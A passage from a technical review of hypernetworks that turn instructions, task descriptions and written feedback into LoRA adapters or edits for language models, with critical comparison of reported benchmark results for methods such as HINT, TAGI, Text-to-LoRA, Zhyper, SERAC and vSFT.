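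The advantage also shrank as the number of training tasks grew. In a pilot study with about 100 training tasks, HNet raised ROUGE-2 from 0.101 to 0.123, or 21%. With the fullest instructions, its gain on the 33 tasks was 3.6% after training on 306 tasks and 2.7% after 916. Ye and Ren found the reverse with Hypter, which helped only after training on more tasks. The pilot used only a tenth of the validation data, so the 21% may be unreliable, but nothing in these results suggests that HNet's advantage would grow with more training tasks.

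On the 81 tasks from more familiar categories, ordinary training gave the best score, 0.137, after 916 training tasks, with one worked example and no long description. Adding the description lowered this to 0.116, while HNet's score fell only from 0.133 to 0.124. The extra text therefore hurt HNet less, but when a worked example was available, the best option was to give the ordinary model the example alone.

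Results with BART-large were mixed. After training on 916 tasks, HNet improved performance on the 33 tasks by an average of 31%, compared with 24% for HNet-MAML and 6% for plain MAML. Nearly all of the gain again came from hard tasks. HNet gained 101% on these but lost 1% on medium tasks and 7% on easy ones, while HNet-MAML lost 2% on medium tasks and 8% on easy ones. Deb and colleagues suspect that HNet-MAML suffered because the larger model left room only for small batches on their single graphics card. They also list the losses on easy tasks as a limitation, along with the extra memory and the number of settings to tune.

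### Separating the hypernetwork from the prompt

Both Hypter and HNet give the instruction to the hypernetwork and also keep it in the main model's prompt. Their results therefore show what a hypernetwork adds to instruction tuning, but not whether it can convey a task by itself. *HINT* (Ivison, Bhagia and colleagues, 2022) tested this by running Hypter on Natural Instructions V2 and giving the task definition only to the hypernetwork. The table shows ROUGE-L scores (0 to 100) on the 119 unseen English tasks. Tk-Instruct had the definition in its prompt.

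| Size of main model | Hypter | Tk-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 12.1 | 35.3 |
| 3 billion | 16.8 | 48.9 |
| 11 billion | 15.5 | 53.6 |

A three-billion-parameter model trained without any instructions scored 12.4, so Hypter's adapters conveyed very little about the tasks. Adding two worked examples raised Tk-Instruct's score at every size but lowered Hypter's. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of HyperTuning via Gisting* (2024), HyperLlama, a later hypernetwork for the language model Llama 2, also did much better when the main model could read the instruction itself.

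When the main model reads the whole prompt, the hypernetwork adds little. On another collection of tasks, Ivison and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 64.4% with ordinary instruction tuning, 64.6% with Hypter, 65.4% with their own hypernetwork, and 65.5% with ordinary training plus some extra adapter weights. They concluded that their hypernetwork could not improve on the baseline by customising it for each task, and that it was mainly useful for reducing the computation needed to process long instructions.

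This makes it hard to accept the more favourable account in *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), a survey that cites Hypter and HNet as evidence that hypernetworks generalise better than putting the instruction and the input together in the prompt. The survey attributes the advantage to encoding the two separately, but both systems also put them together in the prompt. Ivison and colleagues are more cautious about HNet and MAML, crediting them with some improvement on difficult unseen tasks but not good zero-shot performance overall.

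HNet keeps KnowledgeEditor's way of building an update, in which a few vectors determine the change to a whole weight matrix. This method doesn't depend on labels, so it works for instructions as well as corrections. HNet could not keep the fine-tuning gradient, the target answer, the locality constraint or the frozen main model, which are what made KnowledgeEditor an editor. The gradient was probably the hardest to replace, since even KnowledgeEditor learned slowly without it. HNet has to learn from its training tasks how an instruction should change the weights, and a few hundred tasks may be too few for that. Ivison and colleagues found that pretraining the hypernetwork on ordinary text, which needs no labelled tasks, was essential when the hypernetwork had to convey the instruction through the weights alone.

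## Generating adapters from task descriptions

When a model can read an instruction in its prompt, generating weights from that instruction is useful only if the weights improve the model's answers or reduce its computation. In Hypter and in Deb and colleagues' hypernetwork, the main model still read the instruction with every input, so the generated weights could improve its answers but not reduce its computation. Several later systems remove the instruction from the prompt, which lets researchers compare the generated weights with the instruction itself.

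### HINT: reading the instruction once

Ivison and colleagues designed their hypernetwork, HINT, mainly to reduce computation. Suppose someone wants titles for 100 news items of 100 tokens each, and the instruction with its examples is 500 tokens long. A model with the instruction in its prompt processes 600 tokens per item, or 60,000 in all. HINT processes the instruction once and then only the items, for a total of 10,500 tokens. For n inputs of i tokens each and an instruction of t tokens, the totals are n(t + i) and t + ni.

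The main model is T5, whose encoder reads the input and whose decoder writes the answer. For a new task, HINT works as follows:

1. T5's own encoder turns the instruction into a series of vectors, one per token.
2. A set of trained query vectors collects information from this series through attention. Each query vector is responsible for one column of an adapter or one vector of a prefix, an extra sequence that the attention layers read alongside the input.
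3. Small networks turn the collected information into those columns and vectors.
4. The program inserts the adapters and prefixes into T5 and runs it on each input without the instruction.

HINT generates an adapter column by column, so it can use the same small network for every column. With 512 columns, that network needs 1/512 as many weights as one that outputs the whole matrix at once.

HINT also keeps the encoded instruction from step 1 and gives it to the decoder together with the encoded input. The table shows the effect of this for a three-billion-parameter model on the 119 unseen tasks of Natural Instructions V2. The bottleneck adapters are small two-layer networks added beside T5's layers.

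| What the model receives about the task | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.4 |
| Generated LoRA, rank 128 | 12.1 |
| Generated bottleneck adapters | 30.1 |
| Generated bottleneck adapters and prefixes | 32.1 |
| Encoded instruction | 40.9 |
| Encoded instruction, generated adapters and prefixes | 47.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 48.9 |

The encoded instruction alone helped more than all the generated weights. The decoder can probably use it to recover exact wording, such as a list of permitted answers, that a fixed set of weights doesn't preserve. So HINT still uses the instruction for every input, but in already encoded form. Generated LoRA weights scored no better than providing no task information, and raising their rank to 512 hardly helped.

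The complete system scored within two points of prompting and used about 38% of the computation. With 11 billion parameters, it was 2.5 points behind, or 4.1 when both methods also received two worked examples. Ivison and colleagues emphasise that HINT scores higher for the same amount of computation. That is clear for the smaller models, but the 11-billion-parameter HINT with worked examples scored 56.4, about the same as a three-billion-parameter model that read everything in its prompt, which scored 56.6 with slightly more computation.

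### TAGI: imitating adapters trained on data

HINT learns only from the right answers to its training tasks. Liao, He and colleagues (2024), in *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning*, suspected that this gives a hypernetwork too little guidance. For their system, TAGI, they first used labelled data to train a separate LoRA adapter for each of 60 categories of task. They then trained the hypernetwork on a sum of three losses:

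L = L_pred + λ₁ · L_KL + λ₂ · L_ins

L_pred is the usual loss on the right answer. L_KL is the KL divergence between a teacher's outputs and those of the model with the generated adapter. The teacher uses the adapter trained on data and also has the instruction in its prompt, so this term resembles context distillation. L_ins is the squared difference between the weights of the generated adapter and those of the trained one. Generating an adapter for a new task requires only the task's instruction.

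| Method (ROUGE-L) | 250 million | 3 billion | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 35.3 | 48.0 | 53.6 |
| HINT | 33.3 | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| TAGI | 35.3 | 48.4 | 52.3 |

At three billion parameters, TAGI seems to match prompting but not beat it, because its lead depends on which score is used for the prompting baseline. Liao and colleagues quote 48.0, but Ivison and colleagues got 48.9 when they trained the same baseline themselves. With two worked examples, TAGI scored 56.3, compared with 54.0 for the quoted baseline and 56.6 for the retrained one.

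TAGI beats HINT at every size, but imitating trained weights may not be the reason. Liao and colleagues left out L_ins, the loss term for this imitation, for the largest model because training all the separate adapters would have taken too long. TAGI still led HINT by 1.2 points there, the same as at three billion parameters. The gain could come from training on the teacher's outputs or from an extra attention layer that combines each input with the instruction. In a separate experiment with the smallest model, scores were generally lower without L_ins, so copying the weights probably helps somewhat.

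Like HINT, TAGI lets the model read the encoded instruction, which Liao and colleagues found important to its performance. TAGI used 39% as much computation as prompting on these tasks. On another collection, where the instructions are shorter, the measured running time fell by only 12%.

### Text-to-LoRA's inputs and outputs

*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) dropped the encoded instruction and relied on generated weights alone. Its main experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model that can already follow instructions. The model stays frozen, so removing an adapter restores the original exactly, and nothing like MEND's locality loss is necessary.

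The input is a task description in ordinary language. *LoRA Adapters On Tap* reproduces one for mathematical word problems, which includes the instruction to "carefully read each scenario and systematically work through the data". A pretrained embedding model condenses the description into a single vector, whereas HINT's generator can use a vector for every token.

Text-to-LoRA joins this vector to two others, which it learns during training. One stands for a layer of the base model and the other for a type of weight matrix within that layer. From these, a small network computes the two factors of a low-rank update:

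ΔW = BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The hypernetwork processes all the layers and matrix types as one batch, so a single pass produces the complete adapter. *Don't Retrain, Remix* (2026) uses Text-to-LoRA as a baseline for agents that operate websites. It describes a version with one more learned vector, which indicates whether the network should produce A or B.

Most of the hypernetwork's weights are in its last layer, because it has to output so many numbers. A rank-8 adapter for the query and value matrices in Mistral's attention layers contains 3.4 million numbers. The largest version of Text-to-LoRA that generates such an adapter has 55 million weights. Charakorn and colleagues also built a version with 34 million weights, which shares an output layer between the factors A and B, and one with 5 million, which generates the factors one rank at a time.

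### Two ways to train it

Text-to-LoRA can learn either to copy existing adapters or to make the base model answer correctly. Let c be a description, h(c) the adapter generated from it, and Δ an adapter trained on that task's data. The two objectives are:

Reconstruction: minimise the distance between h(c) and Δ, averaged over tasks

Task loss: minimise −log p(y | x, θ + h(c)), averaged over tasks and their examples

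Here θ is the frozen base model, x is an input and y is its correct answer. Training with the reconstruction loss requires a library of trained adapters, but the base model does not have to run. The task loss does not need adapters trained in advance, but each training step runs the base model on labelled examples and backpropagates through it to the hypernetwork.

Reconstruction works well for tasks in the library. After training on nine adapters, Text-to-LoRA could regenerate them from descriptions with about the same benchmark performance. It can also store hundreds of adapters, although Sakana AI's *Text-to-LoRA*, a summary by the researchers' employer, calls this compression "lossy". On unseen tasks, Text-to-LoRA averaged 61.8% when trained by reconstruction and 66.3% when trained on the task loss, according to The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*. Charakorn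 and colleagues attribute the difference to the task loss placing similar tasks closer together.

Copying generalises worse, possibly because many pairs of LoRA factors B and A have the same product. For example, if each factor is one number, the pairs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both give an update of 6. If two similar tasks had these pairs as their adapters, a hypernetwork that averaged the pairs would produce (0, 0) and an update of zero, whereas averaging their products would still give 6.

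*LoRAGen* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this problem in a library of adapters for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5. When one task's adapter was compared with 111 others, tasks with more similar descriptions tended to have more similar full updates ΔW, but the similarity of their factors was almost unrelated to that of their descriptions. The result for full updates is encouraging for the whole approach, since a description can predict an update only if similar descriptions go with similar updates. The comparison also explains the advantage of the task loss, which depends on the factors only through their product.

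Huang and colleagues' method still learns from existing adapters, but it compares the direction of the full updates and their largest singular values. These values measure how strongly an update acts along its main directions. With FLAN-T5, the method's adapters reached 96.0% of the performance of separately trained ones on familiar tasks, but with Gemma-2-2B they reached only 72.7%. On seven unseen tasks, the method scored 40.2%, nearly five points above competing methods.

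### The same description in the prompt

For the main test, Charakorn and colleagues trained Text-to-LoRA on 479 tasks from the Natural Instructions collection, with 128 descriptions of each. They excluded ten datasets that overlapped with the test benchmarks. The average scores on ten benchmarks were 55.8% for the plain model, 60.6% with the description in the prompt, 66.3% with one adapter trained on all 479 tasks, and 67.7% with an adapter generated from the description.

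In *Zhyper*, Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025) trained the adapters again and got slightly lower averages. The table combines their results with the original figures for the plain model and the prompt. For Text-to-LoRA, they averaged over three descriptions of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Plain model | Description in prompt | One adapter for all tasks | Text-to-LoRA | Adapter trained on this task |
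|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 65.4 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 77.8 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 71.6 | 67.6 | 84.0 | 85.5 | 88.0 |
| HellaSwag (likely endings) | 49.7 | 58.9 | 63.4 | 64.9 | 87.9 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 54.2 | 63.4 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 77.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 72.8 | 77.9 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 86.1 |
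| Winogrande (pronouns) | 45.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 59.8 | 57.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 43.1 | 41.6 | 49.1 | 52.4 | 47.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 40.9 | 40.9 | 47.5 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.2 | 39.0 | 39.6 | 42.3 | – |
| Reported average | 55.8 | 60.6 | 65.4 | 66.4 | – |

Text-to-LoRA beats the plain model with the same description in its prompt by 7.1 points in the original results and 5.8 in the repetition, but the plain model was not trained on the 479 tasks. The shared adapter was trained on them and is the same for every benchmark, so its gain does not depend on the descriptions. In the original results, that gain is 10.5 of the 11.9 points by which Text-to-LoRA beats the plain model without the description. Generating a different adapter for each description adds the remaining 1.4.

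Text-to-LoRA's lead over the shared adapter is even smaller in the replication by Abdalla and colleagues. They report a difference of one point, but the shared adapter's ten scores average 65.6, not 65.4, which reduces the lead to 0.8 points. More than three quarters of that comes from the two programming benchmarks. On HumanEval, the lead is 2.7 points, or about four of only 164 problems. Abdalla and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two methods, but a test on ten benchmarks can easily miss a small real effect. When they averaged over three adapter sizes, Text-to-LoRA led by 65.6 to 64.0.

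A fairer baseline would be a model with the shared adapter that also gets the task description in its prompt. Abdalla and colleagues' table does not include one. The HINT and TAGI papers do include that kind of baseline, an instruction-tuned model with the instruction in its prompt, and neither method clearly beat it.

The choice of benchmarks also makes it hard to tell how much information about the task the generated weights carry. A mathematical word problem or a yes/no question makes clear what kind of answer it needs, and the plain model scored 55.8% without a description. A news article alone could call for a title, a summary or a translation. Many inputs in Natural Instructions are ambiguous in this way, which probably explains why the model trained without instructions did so badly there.

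Results from Hyperdecoders, an older kind of hypernetwork, support this reading. Hyperdecoders generate a new adapter from each input without using a task description, and they averaged 67.3% on the same ten benchmarks, close to Text-to-LoRA's original 67.7%. The questions apparently contained about as much useful information as the descriptions. Generating an adapter for every input takes more compute, so Text-to-LoRA is still more practical.

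Training on the new task still works better when the task is unusual. On the eight benchmarks with complete results in the original study, separately trained adapters averaged 75.8%, Text-to-LoRA 73.9%, the shared adapter 71.9% and the plain model 60.0%. The largest gap in the table above is on HellaSwag, where training on labelled data scored 23 points higher than generating an adapter from a description.

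### How much of the adapter depends on the description

Abdalla and colleagues also tested how little of an adapter a hypernetwork has to generate. In their system, Zhyper, all tasks share the two factors, and the description determines only a short list of numbers z between them:

ΔW = A · diag(z) · B

The factors appear in the opposite order from those in Text-to-LoRA. The matrix diag(z) has the numbers of z on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each number strengthens, weakens or reverses one component of the shared update. At rank 8, z has eight numbers for each weight matrix. Mistral has 64 query and value matrices, so the description controls 512 numbers, whereas Text-to-LoRA would generate 3.4 million.

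Zhyper averaged 65.9%, half a point below Text-to-LoRA and half a point above the reported average of the shared adapter. None of the differences between them are significant. Zhyper has 4.2 million trainable weights, 26 times fewer than the version of Text-to-LoRA in this comparison. If 512 numbers do nearly as well as millions, either tasks differ in fairly few ways that matter to the base model, or these benchmarks require little adaptation to the task. The small advantage of all the generated adapters over the shared one fits the second explanation.

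Abdalla and colleagues argue that a hypernetwork with fewer possible outputs is less likely to overfit its training tasks and should therefore transfer better to unseen ones. Their results on the ten benchmarks do not show this, since the larger Text-to-LoRA scored slightly higher. Abdalla and colleagues also used part of the benchmark data to choose Zhyper's rank and the form of z, which is not possible for a task without labelled examples.

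Zhyper did better in a test on cultures. The researchers trained it on questions and popular answers from Reddit forums about particular countries, such as AskFrance and AskIndia, and gave it descriptions of those countries' cultures. They then tested it on countries that were absent from training, using CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs and everyday life. The values are percentages.

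| Method | Multiple choice | True or false |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 53.9 | 30.5 |
| Short role in prompt | 63.9 | 29.6 |
| Cultural description in prompt | 62.9 | 31.5 |
| One adapter for all countries | 64.9 | 29.1 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 63.6 | 32.1 |
| Zhyper | 67.8 | 36.3 |

Here the generated adapter beat both the description in the prompt and the shared adapter by more than a point or two. Among these results, this is the best evidence that weights generated from a description can improve accuracy. The gain does not hold for generated adapters in general, because Text-to-LoRA was less than a point ahead of the prompt on each test. An unseen country is also a fairly small change from training, because the hypernetwork was trained on the same task with other countries, much as PropMEND's editor was trained on familiar relations before it received new entities.

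When Abdalla and colleagues divided the world into regions instead, the results were mixed. In multiple choice, Zhyper scored higher than the shared adapter on the unseen region of North America (71.8% to 68.4%) but lower on Oceania (69.2% to 76.9%). They suggest that Oceania's cultures differ more from those in training. Chance could also explain the result, since the published percentages for Oceania could come from as few as 26 questions.

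### Descriptions, training tasks and distance

Earlier experiments with InstructEdit and HNet did not show whether those systems used a description's meaning or only treated it as a label. Charakorn and colleagues tested this for Text-to-LoRA by giving it descriptions that did not match the benchmark. The resulting adapters scored lower than those from matching descriptions, so the hypernetwork does adapt its output to the description's content.

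That also makes it sensitive to poor descriptions. The Decoder gives the example of a GSM8K problem about counting sheep. The model got it wrong both without an adapter and with one generated from a generic description. With adapters generated from two descriptions that focused on mathematical reasoning, it found the right answer, using a different calculation each time. A single problem cannot establish the size of the effect. However, a shared adapter does not depend on wording at all, and Text-to-LoRA outperforms it by only about a point on average, so a careless description could easily cancel the benefit.

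Charakorn and colleagues found that Text-to-LoRA performed better on unseen tasks when it was trained on more tasks, and Liao and colleagues found the same for TAGI. The Decoder reports that Text-to-LoRA does best on tasks similar to those in its training and still performs worse than separately trained adapters on complex tasks that are very different from them.

*SkillSmith* (2026) shows more directly that training data can determine whether a method beats prompting. The method finds stored prefixes for related tasks and combines them, along with written information about those tasks, into a prefix for a new task. The researchers rated the outputs on ten held-out tasks from Natural Instructions with Elo scores, which rank competitors by the results of pairwise contests. SkillSmith lost to prompting when trained only on the original collection, but beat it after training on a synthetic collection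 of composite tasks. It did best after training on the synthetic tasks and then on the original ones. After fine-tuning on labelled data for the new task, the top three methods were almost equal.

Adapters generated from descriptions similarly fall short of trained ones in image classification. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) generated adapters for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and tested them on unseen groups of classes. Accuracy was 72.3% without an adapter, 77.5% with a generated one and 91.4% with one trained on the new task's labelled images. The generated adapter therefore achieved about a quarter of the trained adapter's improvement. Model Soups, a simpler method that averages trained weights, reached 75.6%, so more than half of the generated adapter's improvement was possible without a generator. Descriptions that named each task's categories worked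 better than less detailed ones.

### Absorbing a document and learning a task

Some newer hypernetworks also turn text into LoRA adapters, but for a different purpose. *vSFT* (2026) distinguishes task adaptation, as in Text-to-LoRA, from knowledge injection, as in Doc-to-LoRA. In knowledge injection, the input is a document, and the adapted model should answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

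A document contains the facts that the questions will be about, so the hypernetwork only has to preserve them in a form that the base model can use. An instruction such as "Write a title for this article" contains no information about what makes a good title, so the base model must already have that knowledge or the hypernetwork must have learned it from other tasks.

The two purposes also need different training data. SHINE, the hypernetwork that Zheng and colleagues tested with two-step questions, learns by reproducing and completing the text it receives, so any document can serve as its own target and training data is almost unlimited. Text-to-LoRA's task loss requires labelled examples from many different tasks, and Text-to-LoRA had 479 training tasks.

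Pretraining on documents can still prepare a hypernetwork for tasks. Before training HINT on instructions, Ivison and colleagues split web pages into three pieces. The hypernetwork received the first piece, the main model received the second, and both learned to predict the third. This pretraining raised ROUGE-L from 27.4 to 32.1 when the main model received the instruction only through the generated weights, and from 44.0 to 46.3 when its decoder could also read the encoded instruction. Learning to store text in weights evidently helps, but 32.1 is still far below the same model's score when it could read the instruction.

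Success in generating adapters from documents is therefore weak evidence that the approach will work on unseen tasks. Even with documents, putting the text in the prompt can work much better than generating an adapter from it, as it did when SHINE was tested on Zheng and colleagues' two-step questions.

Text-to-LoRA's simple design may be part of the difficulty. *SHINE* (2026) criticises earlier hypernetworks for reusing small networks in a way that limits them to simple tasks. *LatentSkill* (2026) points out that Text-to-LoRA generates the weights for each layer without explicitly modelling how the layers interact. LatentSkill generates adapters from written skills for AI agents. These skills fall between the two purposes, because they can spell out a procedure in detail, as a document would, but the agent has to apply it to new situations.

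### When generated weights save computation

Ivison and colleagues say that HINT is unlikely to save much computation with short instructions or with fewer than about 100 inputs. On a graphics processor, the ordinary model was faster than HINT when the prompts were short. Training HINT also takes more computation than ordinary instruction tuning, because the hypernetwork has to run again for every batch.

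Text-to-LoRA's descriptions are short. The one for mathematical problems has 26 words, or roughly 30 tokens. For 100 questions of 100 tokens each, including the description in every prompt means processing 13,000 tokens. Processing the description only once lowers the total to 10,030, a reduction of 23%. The reduction was 83% in the earlier example, which had 500 tokens of instructions.

Even that saving mostly disappears if the model can reuse its computation on the prompt. Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they process text strictly from left to right. If every prompt begins with the same instruction, the model can store the intermediate results for those tokens, called keys and values, and reuse them. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, adding two worked examples increased computation by almost half for an ordinary T5 model but by only about 2% for GPT-2 XL, which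 stored its results in this way.

The memory taken up by the stored results grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, whereas the size of an adapter is fixed. For Mistral-7B, the keys and values for one token are 65,536 numbers, so a rank-8 adapter takes up as much memory as the stored results for a 52-token description. The adapter would be much smaller than the stored results for a page of detailed instructions, but larger than those for a description as short as the mathematical one.

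## Corrections given in words

Sometimes a person knows what a model does wrong but describes the correction in a sentence instead of supplying a target label. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." The user has not rewritten any email, and MEND would need the rewritten email to compute its gradient.

The sentence also has to determine which inputs the correction covers. This correction should affect an email asking the boss for a day off, but not a message to a friend about the boss. MEND applies the scope it learned in training, but for a correction like this one, some part of the system has to work out the scope from the wording.

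### Storing the correction as text

Mitchell and colleagues addressed such corrections in 2022 with SERAC, which leaves the base model's weights alone and keeps each correction in a memory. They call a stored correction an edit descriptor. It can be a question with its answer, or a description such as "Topic: jazz Sentiment: positive", which asks a chatbot to speak well of jazz. When a new input x arrives, SERAC takes these steps:

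1. A small network called the scope classifier estimates, for each stored descriptor z, the probability g(z, x) that z covers x.
2. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, another small network, the counterfactual model, receives that descriptor together with x and writes the answer.
3. Otherwise the base model answers as usual.

For training, each descriptor comes with an input it covers (x_in), a right output for that input (y_in) and an input it does not cover (x_out). The two networks train separately on these losses:

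Scope classifier: −log g(z, x_in) − log(1 − g(z, x_out))

Counterfactual model: −log p(y_in | z, x_in)

SERAC therefore needs labels during training, but someone making a correction later supplies only the descriptor.

Mitchell and colleagues used ConvSent, the dataset of chatbot attitudes towards nearly 16,000 topics, to test descriptions without labels. Edit success combines how strongly the chatbot favours replies with the requested attitude and whether it stays on topic. Chance level is about 0.5.

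| Method | Edit success | Change on other topics (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.494 | 2.149 |
| ENN | 0.502 | 3.546 |
| Descriptor in the base model's prompt | 0.506 | 0 |
| SERAC | 0.991 | 0 |

Plain fine-tuning is missing from the comparison because a descriptor contains no label to train on. The two gradient-based editors did no better than chance and disturbed the chatbot's replies on other topics. Applying several edits at once does not explain the failure, since MEND scored 0.823 and ENN 0.786 with ten simultaneous question-and-answer edits. An editor could take a gradient from the descriptor's own words, as PropMEND does with a plain statement, but that gradient only shows how to make those words more likely. The editor would still have to learn to turn it into a weight change that produces friendly remarks about jazz.

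Putting the descriptor in the prompt also failed. SERAC's counterfactual model started from the same 90-million-parameter chatbot as the base model, so its success must come from its training on descriptors. That training amounts to instruction tuning for a single kind of instruction. The tests used new topics but the same kind of edit as in training.

Deciding what a correction covers was harder than applying it. On difficult questions that a factual edit should affect, the counterfactual model was right 98.7% of the time, but the classifier classified only 85.5% of them as covered. In fact-checking, the classifier excluded only 70.6% of the closely related claims that an edit should not affect.

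### Patches and free-form sentences

Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, have the developer state the scope. Each patch has the form "If c, then q", for example "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". One added component, the gating head, estimates the probability g that condition c holds for an input x. Another, the interpreter head I, predicts the label from x and the consequence q. The system then blends this prediction with the original model's, f(x):

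g · I(x, q) + (1 − g) · f(x)

Suppose the original model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 30% chance of being positive, the interpreter gives it 95%, and g is 0.9. The blended prediction is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30%, or 88.5%. For a review that mentions police finding a bomb in the restaurant, g should be close to zero, which leaves the original prediction almost unchanged.

Both heads learn from reviews and patches that the researchers generated from templates. Many contain invented words such as "wug", whose meaning changes from one example to the next, so the model can find the right label only by using the patch.

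In one test, each review praised the food and criticised the service, or the reverse, and a patch told the model which of the two should decide the label. The original model gave the requested label 52.1% of the time, the model with the patch in its prompt 55.7%, and the patched model 79.6%. In another test, which asked whether a text describes two people as married, seven patches raised the F1 score from 65.5 to 72.9. Fine-tuning needed more than 100 labelled examples to match this. Six of the seven patches lowered the score when used alone, because the gating head often applied them to the wrong texts. With all seven available, the system could choose the one whose condition best fitted the text.

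Murty and colleagues had to write the templates in advance, and they expect poor results on new types of patch, such as one that requires counting. Their system also applies only one patch to each input. They did not test any of the gradient-based editors.

*DUnE* (Akyürek, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed format with edits written as ordinary sentences. Its 951 edits include arithmetic such as "72x33 equals 2,376", scientific principles, news items and warnings against stereotypes. Separate questions test whether the model can use each edit, for instance in a word problem that requires the product. The paper describes MEND and KnowledgeEditor but does not test them, so the only gradient-based method in its comparison is fine-tuning on the text of all the edits. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

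| Method | New information | Arithmetic | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 39.9 | 43.0 | 55.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 38.6 | 43.0 | 54.4 |
| Edit found by matching words, in prompt | 88.6 | 42.9 | 61.5 |
| Version of SERAC | 40.2 | 59.9 | 55.0 |
| Correct edit in prompt | 90.2 | 82.3 | 62.4 |

Fine-tuning on the sentences did not help here, although it helped a few other models on some subjects. Searching the stored edits for matching words worked well for news, where a question and its edit share names and dates, but not for word problems. The search also put an edit in the prompt for every question, relevant or not, and generally lowered accuracy on questions that no edit should affect. The SERAC version's counterfactual model was the base model with the edit in its prompt. Akyürek and colleagues suspect SERAC did poorly on news and science because its classifier had been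 trained on different material.

Adding a relevant correction to the prompt can make a model's errors more common. Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, gave stereotyped answers to 61.1% of one set of questions, and to 78.6% when the prompt included the relevant warning against the stereotype.

### Turning a sentence into training examples

Stephan and colleagues make up for the missing label by generating a small dataset from the sentence. GPT-4 writes prompts to which the feedback applies, as well as similar prompts to which it does not. The model to be corrected answers them all, then revises its answers to the relevant prompts in line with the feedback. Training uses the sum of three losses:

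L = L_DPO(relevant) + λ₁ · L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ · L_SFT(similar but irrelevant)

L_DPO rewards the model for preferring its revised answer to its original one. Each L_SFT term is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss on original answers that the model should keep. The objective resembles the way a model editor combines edit and locality losses, but it also includes inputs that misleadingly resemble those the correction applies to, which MEND's training almost entirely lacks.

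With Mistral-7B and 100 pieces of feedback, the researchers measured how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied and how much its behaviour changed where it did not. Putting the feedback in the prompt scored 0.68 and 0.50, and their method scored 0.56 and 0.15. With their method, the model followed the feedback somewhat less well, but its behaviour changed much less where the feedback did not apply. When they replaced the loss on original answers with a KL penalty, the kind that MEND uses, the model followed the feedback considerably less well.

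As in context distillation, the model has to interpret the text well enough to produce its own training targets. Each new sentence of feedback also requires a separate training run and its own dataset, which in these experiments had 960 unrelated and 960 similar prompts. A hypernetwork that takes feedback as input can do most of that work in advance.

### Feedback after a failed attempt

*vSFT* (verbally supervised fine-tuning), a system from November 2026, applies this idea to agents, language models that act in an environment over many steps. The main experiments use Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. For a household task such as putting a clean tomato in the microwave, the procedure is:

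1. The hypernetwork reads the general prompt, which lists the possible actions, and a few worked examples. It turns them into a LoRA adapter.
2. The agent attempts the task with this adapter. Its own prompt contains only the task and what has happened so far in this attempt.
3. If the attempt fails, a supervisor writes feedback. The supervisor is another language model or the agent's own base model. The feedback consists of a reflection on what went wrong and a skill, which is advice that could also help with other tasks.
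4. The hypernetwork reads the general prompt and examples again, together with the most recent feedback, and generates a new adapter that replaces the old one.
5. The agent tries again. The cycle ends when it succeeds or has made ten attempts.

The supervisor gets the general prompt, the task, the complete failed attempt, its earlier feedback, and a different task with a successful solution, but not the right actions for the current task. The environment also reports whether each attempt succeeded. A user's complaint about emojis contains much less information, and many everyday tasks, including title writing, have no automatic test of success.

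To collect training data, the researchers ran agents on training tasks with the feedback in the prompt, a method called Reflexion. They kept only the successful attempts and divided them into steps. Each training example has a condition c (the general prompt, worked examples and feedback), a query q (the task and events so far) and the action a that the agent took next. The hypernetwork has to make the agent take the same action without the condition in its prompt:

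L = −log p(a | q, θ + h(c)), averaged over all steps

This is Text-to-LoRA's task loss with different inputs. θ is again the frozen base model, h(c) is the generated adapter, and the target labels are successful actions. Like Text-to-LoRA, vSFT has no locality loss.

The researchers compare the written feedback to the error signal in backpropagation. MEND receives that signal directly, as δ, whereas the hypernetwork in vSFT has to learn from labelled actions how to turn words into a weight change.

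The hypernetwork started from the weights of *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), which had been trained on documents. Without further training on agent data, its success rate was close to zero, so being able to store a text in weights was evidently not enough to make an agent act on it.

### Results on household tasks

ALFWorld is a simulated household in which an agent reads descriptions and types commands. The table shows the percentage of tasks Qwen3-4B solved in ALFWorld's two test sets, with the same base model acting as supervisor.

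| Method | Attempts | Seen | Unseen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt and examples in prompt | 1 | 63.6 | 50.7 | 57.2 |
| General prompt and examples as weights (vSFT) | 1 | 61.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 |
| Feedback in prompt (Reflexion) | Up to 10 | 82.1 | 75.4 | 78.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then Reflexion | Up to 10 | 90.0 | 76.1 | 83.1 |
| Feedback as weights (vSFT) | Up to 10 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 92.7 |

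On the first attempt, vSFT's advantage came entirely from the unseen set. It solved about 17% of the tasks that involve moving two objects, while prompting solved nearly half.

A task counts as solved if any of up to ten attempts succeeds, so some of the improvement could come from repetition alone. But Reflexion had the same number of attempts, and vSFT's success rate was 14 points higher. vSFT also did better on the tasks that both methods had failed at first. In another test, adapters generated from the reflections guided the agent better than the same reflections placed in the prompt.

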